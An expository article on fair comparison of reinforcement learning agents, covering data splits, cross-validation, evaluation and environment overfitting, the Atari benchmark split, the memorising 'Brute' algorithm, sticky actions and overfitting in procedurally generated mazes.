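# Fair comparison of learning agents on fixed benchmark task splits

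## What a fair comparison of learning agents needs

In machine learning, a benchmark is a published collection of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems that different teams built, often years apart and on different computers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the usual method: divide the data into a training set and a test set, let developers use the training set however they like, and rank the results on the test set.

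Learning agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach a goal and improve with experience, are hard to compare fairly. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that such an agent generates its own training data by acting, and that the quality of the data depends on what the agent has already learned. Small differences in conditions can therefore grow into large differences in score. A comparison of two agents is fair only if both face the same tasks under the same conditions and neither team has tuned its agent on the tasks used for scoring.

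### Agents, environments and tasks

Suppose two teams have built agents, A and B, that solve physics puzzles in a simulator. Each puzzle shows a two-dimensional world of balls and bars under gravity, and the goal is for the green ball to end up touching the blue wall. An agent may add one ball of any size anywhere there is room. The simulator then runs to determine whether the green ball reaches the wall. *PHYRE* (Bakhtin et al., 2019) introduced a benchmark of puzzles much like these.

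The simulator is the environment, the system in which an agent acts. Each puzzle, with its starting layout and goal, is a task. Puzzles with the same design and goal but different details, such as where the balls start, belong to the same task template.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions; *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions. Agent A's policy takes a picture of the puzzle and produces a position and a size for the new ball. The environment then returns a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Here the reward is 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that use rewards to improve a policy.

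An episode is one run of this interaction from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. In the puzzle simulator, an episode holds a single action. In a maze or a video game it may hold thousands, and researchers then usually measure the return, which is the sum of the episode's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a common variant that shrinks rewards by a discount factor at each step, so that an agent gains by finishing early. With a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Two teams that discounted differently would publish different numbers for identical behaviour, so a benchmark has to fix its scoring rule as well as its tasks.

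Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before an agent starts learning its policy. They include the learning rate, which controls how far each piece of experience shifts the policy, and the number of layers in a neural network. Developers usually find good values by trying several, which is called tuning.

Chance also affects the comparison. A computer draws its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which expands one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Patterson and colleagues describe an experiment as having one seed for the agent, which determines its neural network's initial state and its random choices of action, and another for the environment, which determines simulated noise and starting states.

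If a team trains its agent ten times with ten seeds, it gets ten somewhat different agents. Patterson and colleagues use an analogy from animal research to distinguish an agent from the algorithm that produces it. An agent is like one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its hyperparameters set is like a subspecies of rat. A published claim that A beats B is nearly always about the algorithms, so a single agent from each is weak evidence for it.

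### Training, validation and test sets

Suppose the simulator comes with 100 puzzles. If team A trained its agent on all of them and then reported how many it could solve, the agent could earn full marks with a stored list of working placements. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, explains that a model that merely repeated the answers it had seen would score perfectly but predict nothing useful about new data. So the teams split the puzzles. They might put 60 in a training set, from which the agents learn, 20 in a validation set, which the developers use to choose between versions of an agent, and 20 in a test set, which they use only for the reported score.

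The need for a separate test set is less obvious than the need for a separate validation set, since the agent never trains on the validation puzzles. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, calls this probably one of the most difficult points about validation for a newcomer, and illustrates it with a coach choosing one archer for a competition. The coach lets every candidate shoot once and picks whoever made the best shot. Any of the poor archers may hit the centre by luck, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one does and gets picked. The winning shot is then a poor predictor of how that archer will do in the competition.

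Team A trains thirty versions of its agent, each with a different learning rate, and scores them all on the 20 validation puzzles. The best version solves 14. It may lead partly because it is more skilled and partly because these 20 puzzles happened to suit it. Picking the top scorer favors lucky versions as well as skilled ones. The luck won't carry over to new puzzles, so 14 out of 20 will on average overstate how well the chosen version solves them.

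Seldin also gives the reason in a more exact form. For a version that the team fixed in advance, each validation puzzle is interchangeable with a new puzzle of the same kind: swap one for another, and the agent stays as it was. Its validation score is therefore an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is correct on average, though any single score may be off. Once the team has used the scores to choose, this no longer holds. Swapping a few validation puzzles might have made a different version the winner, so the winner depends on those particular puzzles. The bias can arise even when there is nothing to choose between. Patterson and colleagues imagine a hundred settings that are in truth equally good: the best of their measured scores creeps upward as the developer tries more of them, while the algorithm stays exactly the same. (How large the effect becomes depends on the number of attempts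 and the number of test tasks.)

The test set corrects this bias, provided that nobody uses it to choose anything. Suppose team A sees a disappointing test score, builds an agent of another type, tunes it properly on the validation set, finds that it does better on the test set, and publishes that second agent. The team has now used the test puzzles to choose between agents, so the published score has the same upward bias as a validation score. Seldin's remedy is to find new data, or to reserve some from the start and leave it unused until the final evaluation. Statistical corrections for the bias also exist.

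An unbiased score can still be noisy. A test set with a single puzzle would give a score of either 0 or 100 percent, which is right on average but almost useless. Moving more puzzles into the validation or test set makes the measurement less noisy but leaves the agent fewer to learn from.

### K-fold cross-validation

That trade-off is a problem with only 100 puzzles. A validation set of 20 takes a quarter of the puzzles left after removing the test set, and the choice of learning rate may depend on which 20 are selected. K-fold cross-validation is the standard way to reduce both problems.

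Team A first sets aside its 20 test puzzles and divides the other 80 into five parts of 16. It takes one candidate learning rate, trains an agent on four of the parts, and scores it on the fifth. It does this five times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the scores, so each of the 80 puzzles is used for validation once and for training four times. The team repeats this for each candidate rate, picks the rate with the best average, and trains a final agent with it on all 80 puzzles. It uses the test set only after training this final agent. Ten candidate rates require fifty training runs, plus one for the final agent, which is a lot of computation when a single run takes days.

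Cross-validation replaces the fixed validation set, but a separate test set is still needed, because the best of ten averages was selected for being the highest and so tends to overstate performance. Seldin describes the standard procedure as a robust and widely used heuristic that has no theoretical guarantees and fails on some constructed examples. Cross-validation also assumes that the parts are independent of one another. If near-copies of one puzzle are in several parts, the agent trains on puzzles very similar to those used to score it. scikit-learn therefore offers a group-wise version, which keeps all members of a group on the same side of each split. For puzzles, the natural group is the task template.

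Patterson and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning has no general-purpose counterpart to this method. If an agent learns and is scored in the same maze, there are no separate tasks to split. The method applies most directly when a benchmark has many separate tasks, as the puzzle simulator does.

The word "fold" has two meanings in this literature. In k-fold cross-validation, a fold is one of the k parts, so team A has five folds of 16 puzzles. Some agent benchmarks use the word for a complete three-way split. Each of PHYRE's ten folds has its own training, validation and test sets, so the test tasks also change from one fold to the next. In that sense, five folds of the puzzle collection would be five different ways of dividing all 100 puzzles.

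### Why two published scores may not be comparable

Suppose team A reports that its agent solves 70 percent of the test puzzles, and a year later team B reports 60 percent for its own. Team A's agent may be better, but the gap may also come from differences in how the teams obtained their numbers.

The teams may have used different tasks. If each made its own random split, A's test puzzles may simply have been easier. Results reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different tasks. PHYRE has two groups of test puzzles, one from templates the agent has trained on and one from unseen templates. *DeepPHY* (2025), a later test suite for models that take in images and text, merges the two groups into one set of 1,000 tasks because it involves no training, which makes the distinction irrelevant. That is reasonable, but a percentage on the merged set does not belong in the same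 table as a percentage on either group. Teams can guard against mismatched tasks by using a fixed split published by the benchmark's designers, or a procedure that produces the same split on every machine.

Random conditions may also have differed. Team A's simulator might have added noise to the balls' motion while team B's did not, or one team might have drawn a lucky seed. A deterministic environment rules out such noise, because the same starting state and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. The agent's own randomness remains, so developers train with several seeds and report the spread. Even with the same seed, two teams' runs can differ from the first step if their software differs. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts random seeds and environments as intrinsic sources of trouble, and hyperparameters and codebases as extrinsic ones.

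The last difference, and the hardest to detect from outside, is that one team may have tuned more on the test tasks. If team A checked its test score after each of fifty changes and kept the changes that helped, while team B checked once, A's 70 percent includes lucky gains that B's 60 percent doesn't. A fixed public split makes such tuning easier because the test tasks are always available. The basic safeguard is a rule that developers tune only on validation tasks. This rule depends on their honesty and self-control, and some later benchmarks went further by withholding the test tasks from developers. Even teams that obey the rule can differ in how much effort they spend tuning on the validation tasks, and a well-tuned new agent will often beat an old one that nobody retuned for the comparison.

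### Repeating, reproducing and generalising

Researchers can check team A's 70 percent result at three levels, and success at one level does not guarantee success at the next.

A team that repeats a run with the same code, seeds and puzzles should get exactly the same score. An exact match shows that the team recorded its conditions fully and that no uncontrolled randomness affected the result. It doesn't show whether the original score was a fluke, because a lucky score would also repeat exactly.

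To reproduce a result, researchers train again with new seeds on the same split and check whether the score stays within the spread that seeds normally cause. Training again with the same seed tests whether the run repeats exactly. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a training framework for the robot simulator Gazebo, reports both checks. Its developers trained a hovering policy five times with one seed and five times with the seeds 1, 5, 25, 42 and 125, keeping the environment's seed, the algorithm's settings and the hardware fixed. The spread among the second five runs measures how far the agent's seed alone can shift the outcome.

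Testing whether the result generalises requires new puzzles. An agent that had stored one working placement for each of the 20 test puzzles would score perfectly on both earlier checks but might fail on a twenty-first puzzle. New puzzles can also vary in novelty. A familiar template with the balls moved requires less generalisation from an agent than a template it has never met. Murphy similarly distinguishes, for video games, between coping with unfamiliar situations within a level and coping with levels the agent has never played.

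The terms for these checks are not standardized. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (2019) uses "repeatability" when the same team reruns its own setup, "reproducibility" when a different team uses that setup, and "replicability" when a different team works without some or all of the original code, data or environment. By these definitions, a second team that reruns the first team's code with the same seeds has reproduced the result, even though the rerun doesn't show how the agent performs with other seeds or other puzzles.

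## Separate environments for tuning and testing (2009–2013)

In the 2000s, reinforcement learning researchers usually tuned and scored their algorithms on the same few public simulators. In Mountain Car, one of the best known, an underpowered car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to climb out, and the agent receives a reward of −1 for every time step this takes. A researcher would try many learning rates and other settings on Mountain Car, keep the best, and publish the algorithm's Mountain Car score with those settings.

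*Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009), a short workshop paper, used an extreme case to show the problem. Earlier research had established the optimal policy for Mountain Car, so a developer could submit a "learning algorithm" that follows this policy from the first episode and never changes it. No other algorithm could do better, since an agent that has to learn the task loses reward while learning. Yet the submitted algorithm cannot learn and would fail on almost any other task.

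Ordinary tuning is a milder version of the same thing. Each setting that a developer keeps because it works on Mountain Car puts a little knowledge of Mountain Car into the algorithm, so the final score reflects both the agent's ability to learn and what its developer already knew. Whiteson, Tanner, Taylor and Stone called this "method overfitting". They took the term from *On method overfitting* (1998), in which Falkenauer warned that research concentrated on one set of benchmark problems may be of little use for practical ones.

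They thought the damage was worse in reinforcement learning than elsewhere because many of its agents learn online, meaning that the reward they collect while learning counts towards the result. Finding new settings for an image classifier on each data set takes extra computer time, but an online agent has to try out bad settings in the real task and loses reward with each attempt.

### Data overfitting and environment overfitting

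Two years later, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues made the argument more precise in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They described an evaluation as an interaction between a designer, who builds an agent, and an evaluator, who scores it. They assumed a selfish designer who wants the highest score even if the agent is useless elsewhere. They believed that most bias is unintentional, but reasoned that if even a selfish designer cannot manipulate an evaluation, honest designers no longer have to worry about their own unconscious choices.

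A test score normally stands for performance over a wider range of conditions, which they called the target distribution. Few people need a policy for Mountain Car itself. Evaluation overfitting occurs when an algorithm does well in the test but not across the target distribution, and they distinguished two forms of it:

- **Data overfitting:** what the agent has learned fits one sample of data so closely that it fails on new data from the same environment.
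- **Environment overfitting:** the learning algorithm itself fits one environment so closely that it performs poorly in other environments for which its designer intended it. (This is the 2009 paper's method overfitting under a new name.)

The agent with the built-in policy succeeds in every new episode of Mountain Car, so fresh data from that simulator would never reveal that its policy is built in. Detecting this requires testing the agent in a different environment.

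Supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, has the opposite weakness. Its data sets are fixed and limited, so data overfitting is a constant danger. Limited data also leaves the designer unsure what process produced the examples, which is a reason to build a method that works for a range of possible processes. In online reinforcement learning, a designer with a public simulator can generate unlimited data and experiment until no uncertainty about the test remains. Whiteson and colleagues therefore concluded that data overfitting is typically not a concern there, but environment overfitting is a serious one.

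Specialization is often desirable, since a company that needs to control one type of helicopter has no use for an algorithm that also plays backgammon. To account for this, Whiteson and colleagues distinguished fitting, which customizes an algorithm to the target distribution and sacrifices environments outside it, from overfitting, which customizes it to the evaluation and sacrifices part of the target distribution. Fitting is always good, and a narrow purpose makes the target distribution smaller. The distribution seldom shrinks to a single environment, because if the designer knew exactly which environment the agent would face, a planning method could compute a good policy and there would be nothing to learn.

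### Open, secret and meta-generalized methodologies

Their remedy was to score each agent on many randomly drawn environments. They defined a generalized environment as a pair, G = (Θ, μ), where Θ is a set of environments and μ a probability distribution over that set. Each environment θ in Θ has its own complete dynamics and rewards. A generalized environment is close to a task template with a stated probability for each variant. The agent's score summarizes many trials, each in a new θ drawn from μ.

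The idea came from the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, which some of the same researchers organized. Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010) explain in *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* that the organizers redesigned the evaluation to encourage robust learning methods. In one of the competition's six problems, the agent had to keep a simulated helicopter as close as possible to a fixed point in an unknown wind. Wind changes how the helicopter responds to the controls, so no single policy hovers well in every trial and the agent has to adapt in flight.

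In an open generalized methodology, the distribution G is public. The designer can draw and experiment in as many environments from G as they like before submitting an agent. The evaluator then draws a new environment for each trial. The designer cannot know in advance which wind the agent will meet, and an agent specialized to one wind will do badly in the others. This protects against both data and environment overfitting. Teams can also use the methodology years apart, because nothing has to stay secret.

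Its weakness is that G may not match the real target distribution well. Suppose the simulator never produces winds above five metres per second, while real winds are often stronger. A designer who knows this limit can build an agent that performs very well in the simulator but crashes in stronger winds. Whiteson and colleagues called this "uncertainty overfitting".

In a secret generalized methodology, the evaluator hides the distribution of environments, G, and gives the designer a fixed set of samples from it for tuning, then tests the agent on different samples. This also makes it risky for the designer to specialize too closely, because many different distributions could have produced the tuning samples. G does not have to be written as a formula, provided that the evaluator can produce enough sample environments. In the 2008 helicopter event, for example, the organizers released ten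 wind settings in advance and decided the result on fifteen runs, each with a newly drawn wind.

When the test environments are secret, designers cannot run the evaluation themselves. They need a neutral third party whom everyone trusts to run it and to guard the secret for as long as anyone wants to compare agents. Whiteson and colleagues considered this feasible for a competition but probably infeasible for comparisons across time. The secrecy ended with the competition in 2008. That July, Tanner (2008) announced in *First Dump of the Secret Code* that he had published the scripts and parameter values behind the test environments, which later researchers could reuse only as an open benchmark. Designers of benchmarks for language-model agents took up hidden test tasks again in the 2020s.

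The meta-generalized methodology is meant to avoid secrecy by adding a second level of random sampling. The evaluator defines H = (Γ, τ), where Γ is a set of generalized environments and τ is a probability distribution over them. In each meta-trial, the evaluator draws one generalized environment, and the agent works through a series of environments drawn from it. For the helicopter, a meta-trial might correspond to an airfield, and each environment within it to one day's wind there. The agent can then learn about the airfield as well as the day. The two levels cannot be merged into one distribution of independent draws, because days at the same airfield are related.

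Here everything is public, but the agent still faces uncertainty about G. This approach requires a large number of trials, because each meta-trial contains many trials and a reliable score needs many meta-trials. Whiteson and colleagues conceded that this could be prohibitive and that secrecy might often be more practical.

### The tile-coding experiment

The same paper includes an experiment meant to show that testing in sampled environments can reveal a benefit that testing in a single environment would miss. The experiment uses tile coding, which divides the range of each measurement, such as the car's position, into cells and stores an estimate of future reward for each cell. The developer normally has to supply the range, and if it is too wide, most of the cells cover values that never occur. Whiteson and colleagues wrote a range-adaptive version, which spreads a fixed number of cells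 over the range of values seen so far and transfers its estimates to a larger grid whenever a value falls outside that range.

On a single public simulator, an agent gains no advantage from being able to work out the range of its observations, because the developer can find the range by experiment and type it in. Researchers therefore built generalized versions of three standard simulators: Mountain Car, Acrobot (a two-jointed arm that has to swing its tip upwards) and Puddle World (a field that the agent crosses while avoiding puddles). The environments sampled from these versions differed in the amount of random noise and in whether episodes started from a fixed or a random state. They also differed in how the simulator transformed the agent's observations, for example by scaling, shifting or inverting them, so the range of values varied widely from one environment to the next.

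The experiment compared three families of agents. The adaptive agents received no information about ranges. The baseline agents used one fixed range, the smallest that covered every environment in the experiment. The third family, which the researchers called cheaters, received the exact range for each environment. The researchers tried the same 3,024 combinations of hyperparameters for each family, running each one for 70,000 time steps in each of 25 tuning environments. Each family's combination with the highest average reward per episode then ran once in each of 100 new test environments.

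The adaptive agents beat the baseline on all three generalized simulators, and the differences were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They roughly matched the cheaters. Every family had the same tuning budget, so extra tuning does not explain the adaptive agents' advantage over the baseline.

The experiment is weak evidence for adaptive tile coding, and the researchers did not present it as such evidence. They wrote that they had designed the distribution to favour the adaptive agents. Patterson and colleagues warn that researchers who create or modify environments may unintentionally favour their own algorithm. A generalized environment makes the designer's choice explicit in μ, but somebody still has to make that choice. The experiment also does not show how much environment overfitting had inflated the scores in earlier publications. Finally, the method requires a lot of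 computation. Tuning one family on one generalized simulator took 75,600 runs, one for each of 3,024 combinations in each of 25 environments.

Averaging scores across many sampled environments can be misleading because the scale of rewards is arbitrary. If Mountain Car gave −1,000 per step instead of −1, the same policies would still be best, but Mountain Car could dominate an average over several simulators and reverse the ranking of two agents. Whiteson and colleagues suggested counting how often one agent outscores another in the same environment and applying a sign test, which checks whether the count could plausibly be due to chance. When they pooled their three simulators, the adaptive agent with the best average was significantly worse by this count than an adaptive agent they had selected through pairwise comparisons.

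### The Atari split and its uneven use

In 2013 Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets an agent play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. The agent typically sees the screen, chooses joystick moves and receives the points it scores. Professional designers made these games for people to enjoy, so researchers could not have shaped them to suit an algorithm.

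Bellemare and his co-authors also separated tuning from testing. They chose hyperparameters on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders), then kept them fixed while evaluating the agents on the remaining games. They called the five games a training set, which can mislead, because the games were used to choose hyperparameters, as a validation set usually is. The agent starts afresh in every test game, learns by playing it, and is scored on it. The test score therefore measures whether one algorithm, with one set of hyperparameters, can learn games on which nobody tuned it.

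This applied the separation that Whiteson and colleagues wanted to a much richer set of environments, but without random sampling. The test games were a fixed public list, and the designer and the evaluator were usually the same person. In *OpenAI Gym* (2016), Brockman and colleagues described the same difficulty with their own public collection of environments. They wrote that without a hidden test set, one has to check that parameter tuning has not overfitted an algorithm to the test problems.

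Many researchers did not keep to the split for the Atari games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed how the field was using the software, by then the basis of hundreds of papers. They found that some researchers selected hyperparameters on the entire suite of games, while others optimized them separately for each game.

Tuning for each game is a more serious departure than tuning on the whole suite. A team that tunes on the whole suite gets a score with the upward bias of a validation score, but it still has to find one group of settings that works on every game. Tuning for each game removes that constraint and repeats the Mountain Car practice up to sixty times. In their 2009 paper, Whiteson and colleagues counted every distinct set of implementation choices as a separate algorithm. By that count, a results table with per-game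 tuning describes dozens of algorithms under one name, and it is unfair to compare it with a table from a team that used one set of hyperparameters throughout.

Machado and colleagues recommended a return to the split because, with only about 60 games, methods might overfit the whole collection. They also explained that researchers often compared results from different procedures because few teams could rerun older algorithms under matching conditions. The usual training run of 200 million frames equals about 38 days of play in a single game.

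Later proposals tried to reduce the work a proper split requires. In *Atari-5* (2022), Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter offered a small group of games, Atari-3-Val, for tuning and five other games for reported results. The five capture a large part of the information in a full evaluation with about a tenth of the work. But Castro (2025) observes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that separate tuning games have become less common, and that researchers often report results on a subset of games that differs from paper to paper.

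Castro also tested whether the choice of games matters by comparing DQN, the algorithm that reached human-level play on many Atari games in 2015, with Rainbow, a later algorithm that adds several improvements. With five seeds per game, their ranking could change dramatically depending on which games he included. A team can therefore influence which algorithm ranks higher through its choice of test games alone. Castro advises researchers to state which games they use for tuning and which for evaluation, keep the two sets disjoint where possible, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation set.

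### Whether fresh data prevents data overfitting

The 2011 paper's claim that data overfitting is seldom a concern in online reinforcement learning has held up less well than its account of environment overfitting. The paper argued that an agent's actions affect what data it sees, so there is no fixed data set to memorize, and that an evaluator can always run the simulator again for new data. That was reasonable for the tile-coding experiment, where each agent learned from scratch in every test environment and its observations took a different form each time.

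Testing an agent on new runs doesn't work when those runs can't differ from earlier ones. The original Arcade Learning Environment was deterministic, and each game began in the same state. Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm that exploits this by searching for a good sequence of moves and replaying it. In an earlier evaluation, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Extra episodes could not have exposed it, because they would all have been identical. One response was sticky actions, which make the game randomly repeat the previous move.

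The argument also fails when developers train an agent on a limited set of levels and then fix its policy before scoring it. The levels then act like labelled examples in supervised learning, and the agent can overfit to them even though each level provides unlimited episodes. In later experiments with mazes and game levels, some agents mastered their training levels but did much worse on new ones, so the 2011 claim does not hold in general.

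## Deterministic games, added randomness and unseen levels (2013–2020)

The original Arcade Learning Environment was deterministic, which helped researchers repeat each other's results but also let the Brute earn high scores by replaying a memorised list of moves. In response, researchers began adding small amounts of randomness to the games in about 2015, and from 2018 they built benchmarks whose test levels were new to the agent. Randomness helped detect agents that had memorised moves, but it mostly failed to detect those that had memorised their training levels.

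### What makes a simulator deterministic

Designers have to work to make a simulator deterministic, because chance can enter in several places.

The starting state has to be identical each time. The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, but resetting its emulator, the program that imitates the console, can leave different values in timers and memory. Machado and colleagues explain that the Arcade Learning Environment contains code to remove these differences, so each game has only one starting state. A simulator that uses random numbers needs a fixed seed. In Chaser, a maze game from the Procgen collection, the enemies seem to move at random, but the level's seed determines their moves.

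For results to match across machines, game time has to advance in fixed steps. The Atari emulator computes one frame, about a sixtieth of a second of play, and then waits for the agent's next action. Some other simulators keep running while the agent computes, so the moment an action takes effect depends on the speed of the computer.

Teams also need to use the same version of the software. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that the list of useful joystick actions for some games changed between versions of the standard Atari library. They attribute one problem with reproducing a Breakout result to this change.

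A deterministic game makes results repeatable and lets a developer replay the exact moment at which an agent failed. Two agents face identical conditions, so neither gets an easier run by luck. If the agent's policy is also deterministic, a single episode gives its exact score.

### How the Brute memorises a game

Machado and colleagues explain how the Brute finds the sequence of moves it replays. It treats every history, meaning the full sequence of actions and screens since the game began, as a separate situation, whereas most learning agents look at the screen and try to work out what to do in situations like the current one. The Brute stores all the histories it has met in a tree, with the start of the game at the root and a branch for each action it has tried.

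For each history h and action a, the Brute keeps an estimate q̂(h, a) of the points it can still collect. In a deterministic game the estimate is

q̂(h, a) = r + max over b of q̂(h′, b),

where r is the reward that followed the action, h′ is the longer history that resulted, and b ranges over the actions available next. Any action that the Brute has not yet tried counts as minus infinity, and a finished game has no points left to collect. After each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last move to the first and updates the estimates along that path. The estimate for the start of the game then equals the score of the best complete sequence found so far. In the next episode the Brute follows that sequence, with an occasional random action in case it leads to something better. These random actions become rarer at points it has visited often.

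One sample of each action is enough because a deterministic game always responds the same way. If moving right and then firing earned ten points once, it always will. In a game with randomness, an agent would have to try the same action many times to learn how likely each outcome is. It would also struggle to return to the same place in the tree, since the probability of repeating a history shrinks exponentially with its length.

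The Brute is best known for beating the best learning method on 45 of 55 games in a 2015 evaluation. Machado and colleagues used a different protocol, running it for 50 million frames on the five games of the 2013 tuning set. It scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but lost on the other three, including Freeway, where it scored 1.1 points against DQN's 32.2. Even so, an algorithm that ignores the screen should not beat a learning agent on any game if the score is supposed to measure skill at playing.

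### Sticky actions

Sticky actions introduce randomness between the agent and the game. At every frame, the environment either carries out the action that the agent has chosen or repeats the action it carried out on the previous frame. If aₜ is the agent's choice at frame t and Aₜ is what the game receives, then

- Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς
- Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

The stickiness ς is usually 0.25. A new action then takes effect at once 75 percent of the time, one frame late about 19 percent of the time and two frames late about 5 percent of the time. In general, the probability of a delay of exactly k frames is ςᵏ(1 − ς). (The formula printed in the paper has ς and 1 − ς the wrong way round.)

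A player who watches the screen hardly notices a delay of one or two frames, but such delays seriously disrupt a memorised plan because they occur at unpredictable moments. A plan with 20 changes of action has a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, of running exactly on schedule. After the first delay, the Brute is in a history that it has probably never seen.

Machado and colleagues tested this on the same five games with the Brute, DQN and a version of Sarsa, an older learning algorithm, that used hand-designed visual features. The Brute's implementation estimated the probabilities of different outcomes, so it could run in a random environment. Each cell below gives the average score in the deterministic game, followed by the score with ς = 0.25.

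| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost more than 60 percent of its score on every game and 96 percent on Asterix, where it had been far ahead. DQN never lost more than 11 percent. Sarsa lost up to 19 percent, so the rule also slightly lowers the scores of some learners that don't exploit determinism. Later agents have far surpassed these algorithms, which date from 2017 and earlier, but the contrast between the columns still matters. It is large enough that the small number of games is not much of a concern.

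Stronger agents may lose more from sticky actions. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under all the recommendations of Machado and colleagues, its median score over the Atari games fell from 4.20 to 2.61 percent of the human world record. That drop is nearly as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow, so a table that mixed the two protocols could hide several years of progress or show progress that didn't happen. But besides adding sticky actions, the new protocol withheld the signal that the agent had lost a life and offered all 18 joystick actions in every game instead of only the useful ones. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three changes.

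### Other ways to add randomness

Before sticky actions became standard, researchers used several other methods, which Machado and colleagues compare.

The simplest way to add randomness is to begin each test episode with a random number of idle moves, called no-ops. This stops a single memorised sequence from working without taking any control away from the agent. However, it has no effect in some games, such as Freeway, and all games remain deterministic after the start. With at most k idle moves, there are only k + 1 possible openings, so an algorithm like the Brute can memorise a plan for each.

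Human starts place the agent at a random point from a recording of human play. This tests the agent in more varied situations, but human starts share the weakness of no-ops, and someone has to choose the starting points. Scores from different starting points are also not comparable. An agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it takes over late in the game.

Action noise occasionally replaces the agent's choice with a random action. The randomness lasts for the whole episode, but one random action can ruin good play. In Q\*bert, for example, a single wrong hop can send the character off the edge of the pyramid. Under sticky actions, by contrast, an agent that sees the danger can release the joystick before landing, and the earlier move will probably not continue long enough to matter.

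Random frame skips, which OpenAI Gym used, make each action last for a random number of frames. Like sticky actions, they affect only the timing, but the agent cannot react to events until the current action ends, and it has perfect reflexes because every new action takes effect immediately. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), which introduced a Sonic the Hedgehog benchmark, combined the two ideas in a "sticky frame skip". Each action normally lasts four frames, and with probability 0.25 it starts one frame late.

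Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions because this method adds randomness throughout the episode, needs no hand-picked starting points and leaves most of the control with the agent. They supported this choice mainly by reasoning, since they published scores for the Brute only with and without sticky actions, not with the other methods. They also reproduced a 2015 experiment in which Hausknecht and Stone trained game-playing networks by artificial evolution. Networks that had memorised deterministic games did much worse under no-ops, action noise and repeated actions. Networks trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when conditions changed.

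### Why random environments can still be repeatable

Experiments with added randomness can still be reproducible, because the environment uses a seeded pseudo-random generator to decide whether to repeat an action. If a team publishes its seeds and software versions, another team can reproduce every sticky action on the same frame.

The seed should be set once for the whole experiment, though, and not reset with each episode. If it were reset, the same actions would stick in every episode, so the environment would be deterministic again and the Brute could memorise the delays along with the game. The standard settings that Toromanoff and colleagues propose therefore keep the same starting state but vary the seed.

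Researchers also disagreed about whether randomness should apply during training or only during the test. The Go-Explore algorithm achieved record scores on the very difficult game Montezuma's Revenge by training without randomness. Its developers argued for benchmarks of both kinds. Toromanoff and colleagues required the same conditions in training and testing, arguing that this is closer to realistic tasks. Either rule can support a fair comparison, but an agent trained in a deterministic game has an advantage over one that wasn't, so their scores should not be ranked together.

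### Mazes that agents memorised despite the randomness

The Brute is an extreme case that few researchers would submit as a serious agent. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) asked whether added randomness also works for agents that learn with neural networks. They used simple mazes in which an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids those with negative ones. A seed determined each maze's layout, and the researchers used separate seeds for training and testing. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. The highest possible reward was always 2.1.

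On the easiest type of maze, the best agents scored 2.1 on their training mazes, whatever the size of the training set. On new mazes, agents with the type of network common in image recognition averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. The training score therefore did not show whether an agent had learned to solve mazes in general or only the ones it trained on.

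To find out how much an agent could memorise, Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of the rewards in the training mazes. With a flipping probability of 0.5, an object's appearance gives no information about whether it is good or bad, so the only way to score well is to remember each maze. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still scored 2.0 in training, but slightly below zero in testing. With 10,000 mazes the training score fell to 1.2, which suggests that the networks were running out of capacity.

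The researchers then tried using random starting positions and sticky actions both to improve training and to detect overfitting. Adding either one during training raised test scores a little, but agents could still learn the randomly labelled mazes almost perfectly. Neither method detected overfitting. Agents that had trained without randomness and did badly on new mazes kept their high scores when the researchers retested them on the training mazes with sticky actions, random starts or both. Even when the researchers varied the stickiness, the retests barely distinguished agents trained on 10 mazes from agents trained on 10,000.

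The likely reason is that these agents, which are neural networks, memorised responses to what they see, while the Brute memorises a sequence of moves and is derailed by one late move. An agent that ends up one square away from its usual path still sees a familiar maze and can walk back to the route. Sticky actions test whether an agent reacts to its surroundings, and an agent can do that well in ten familiar mazes but fail in a new one.

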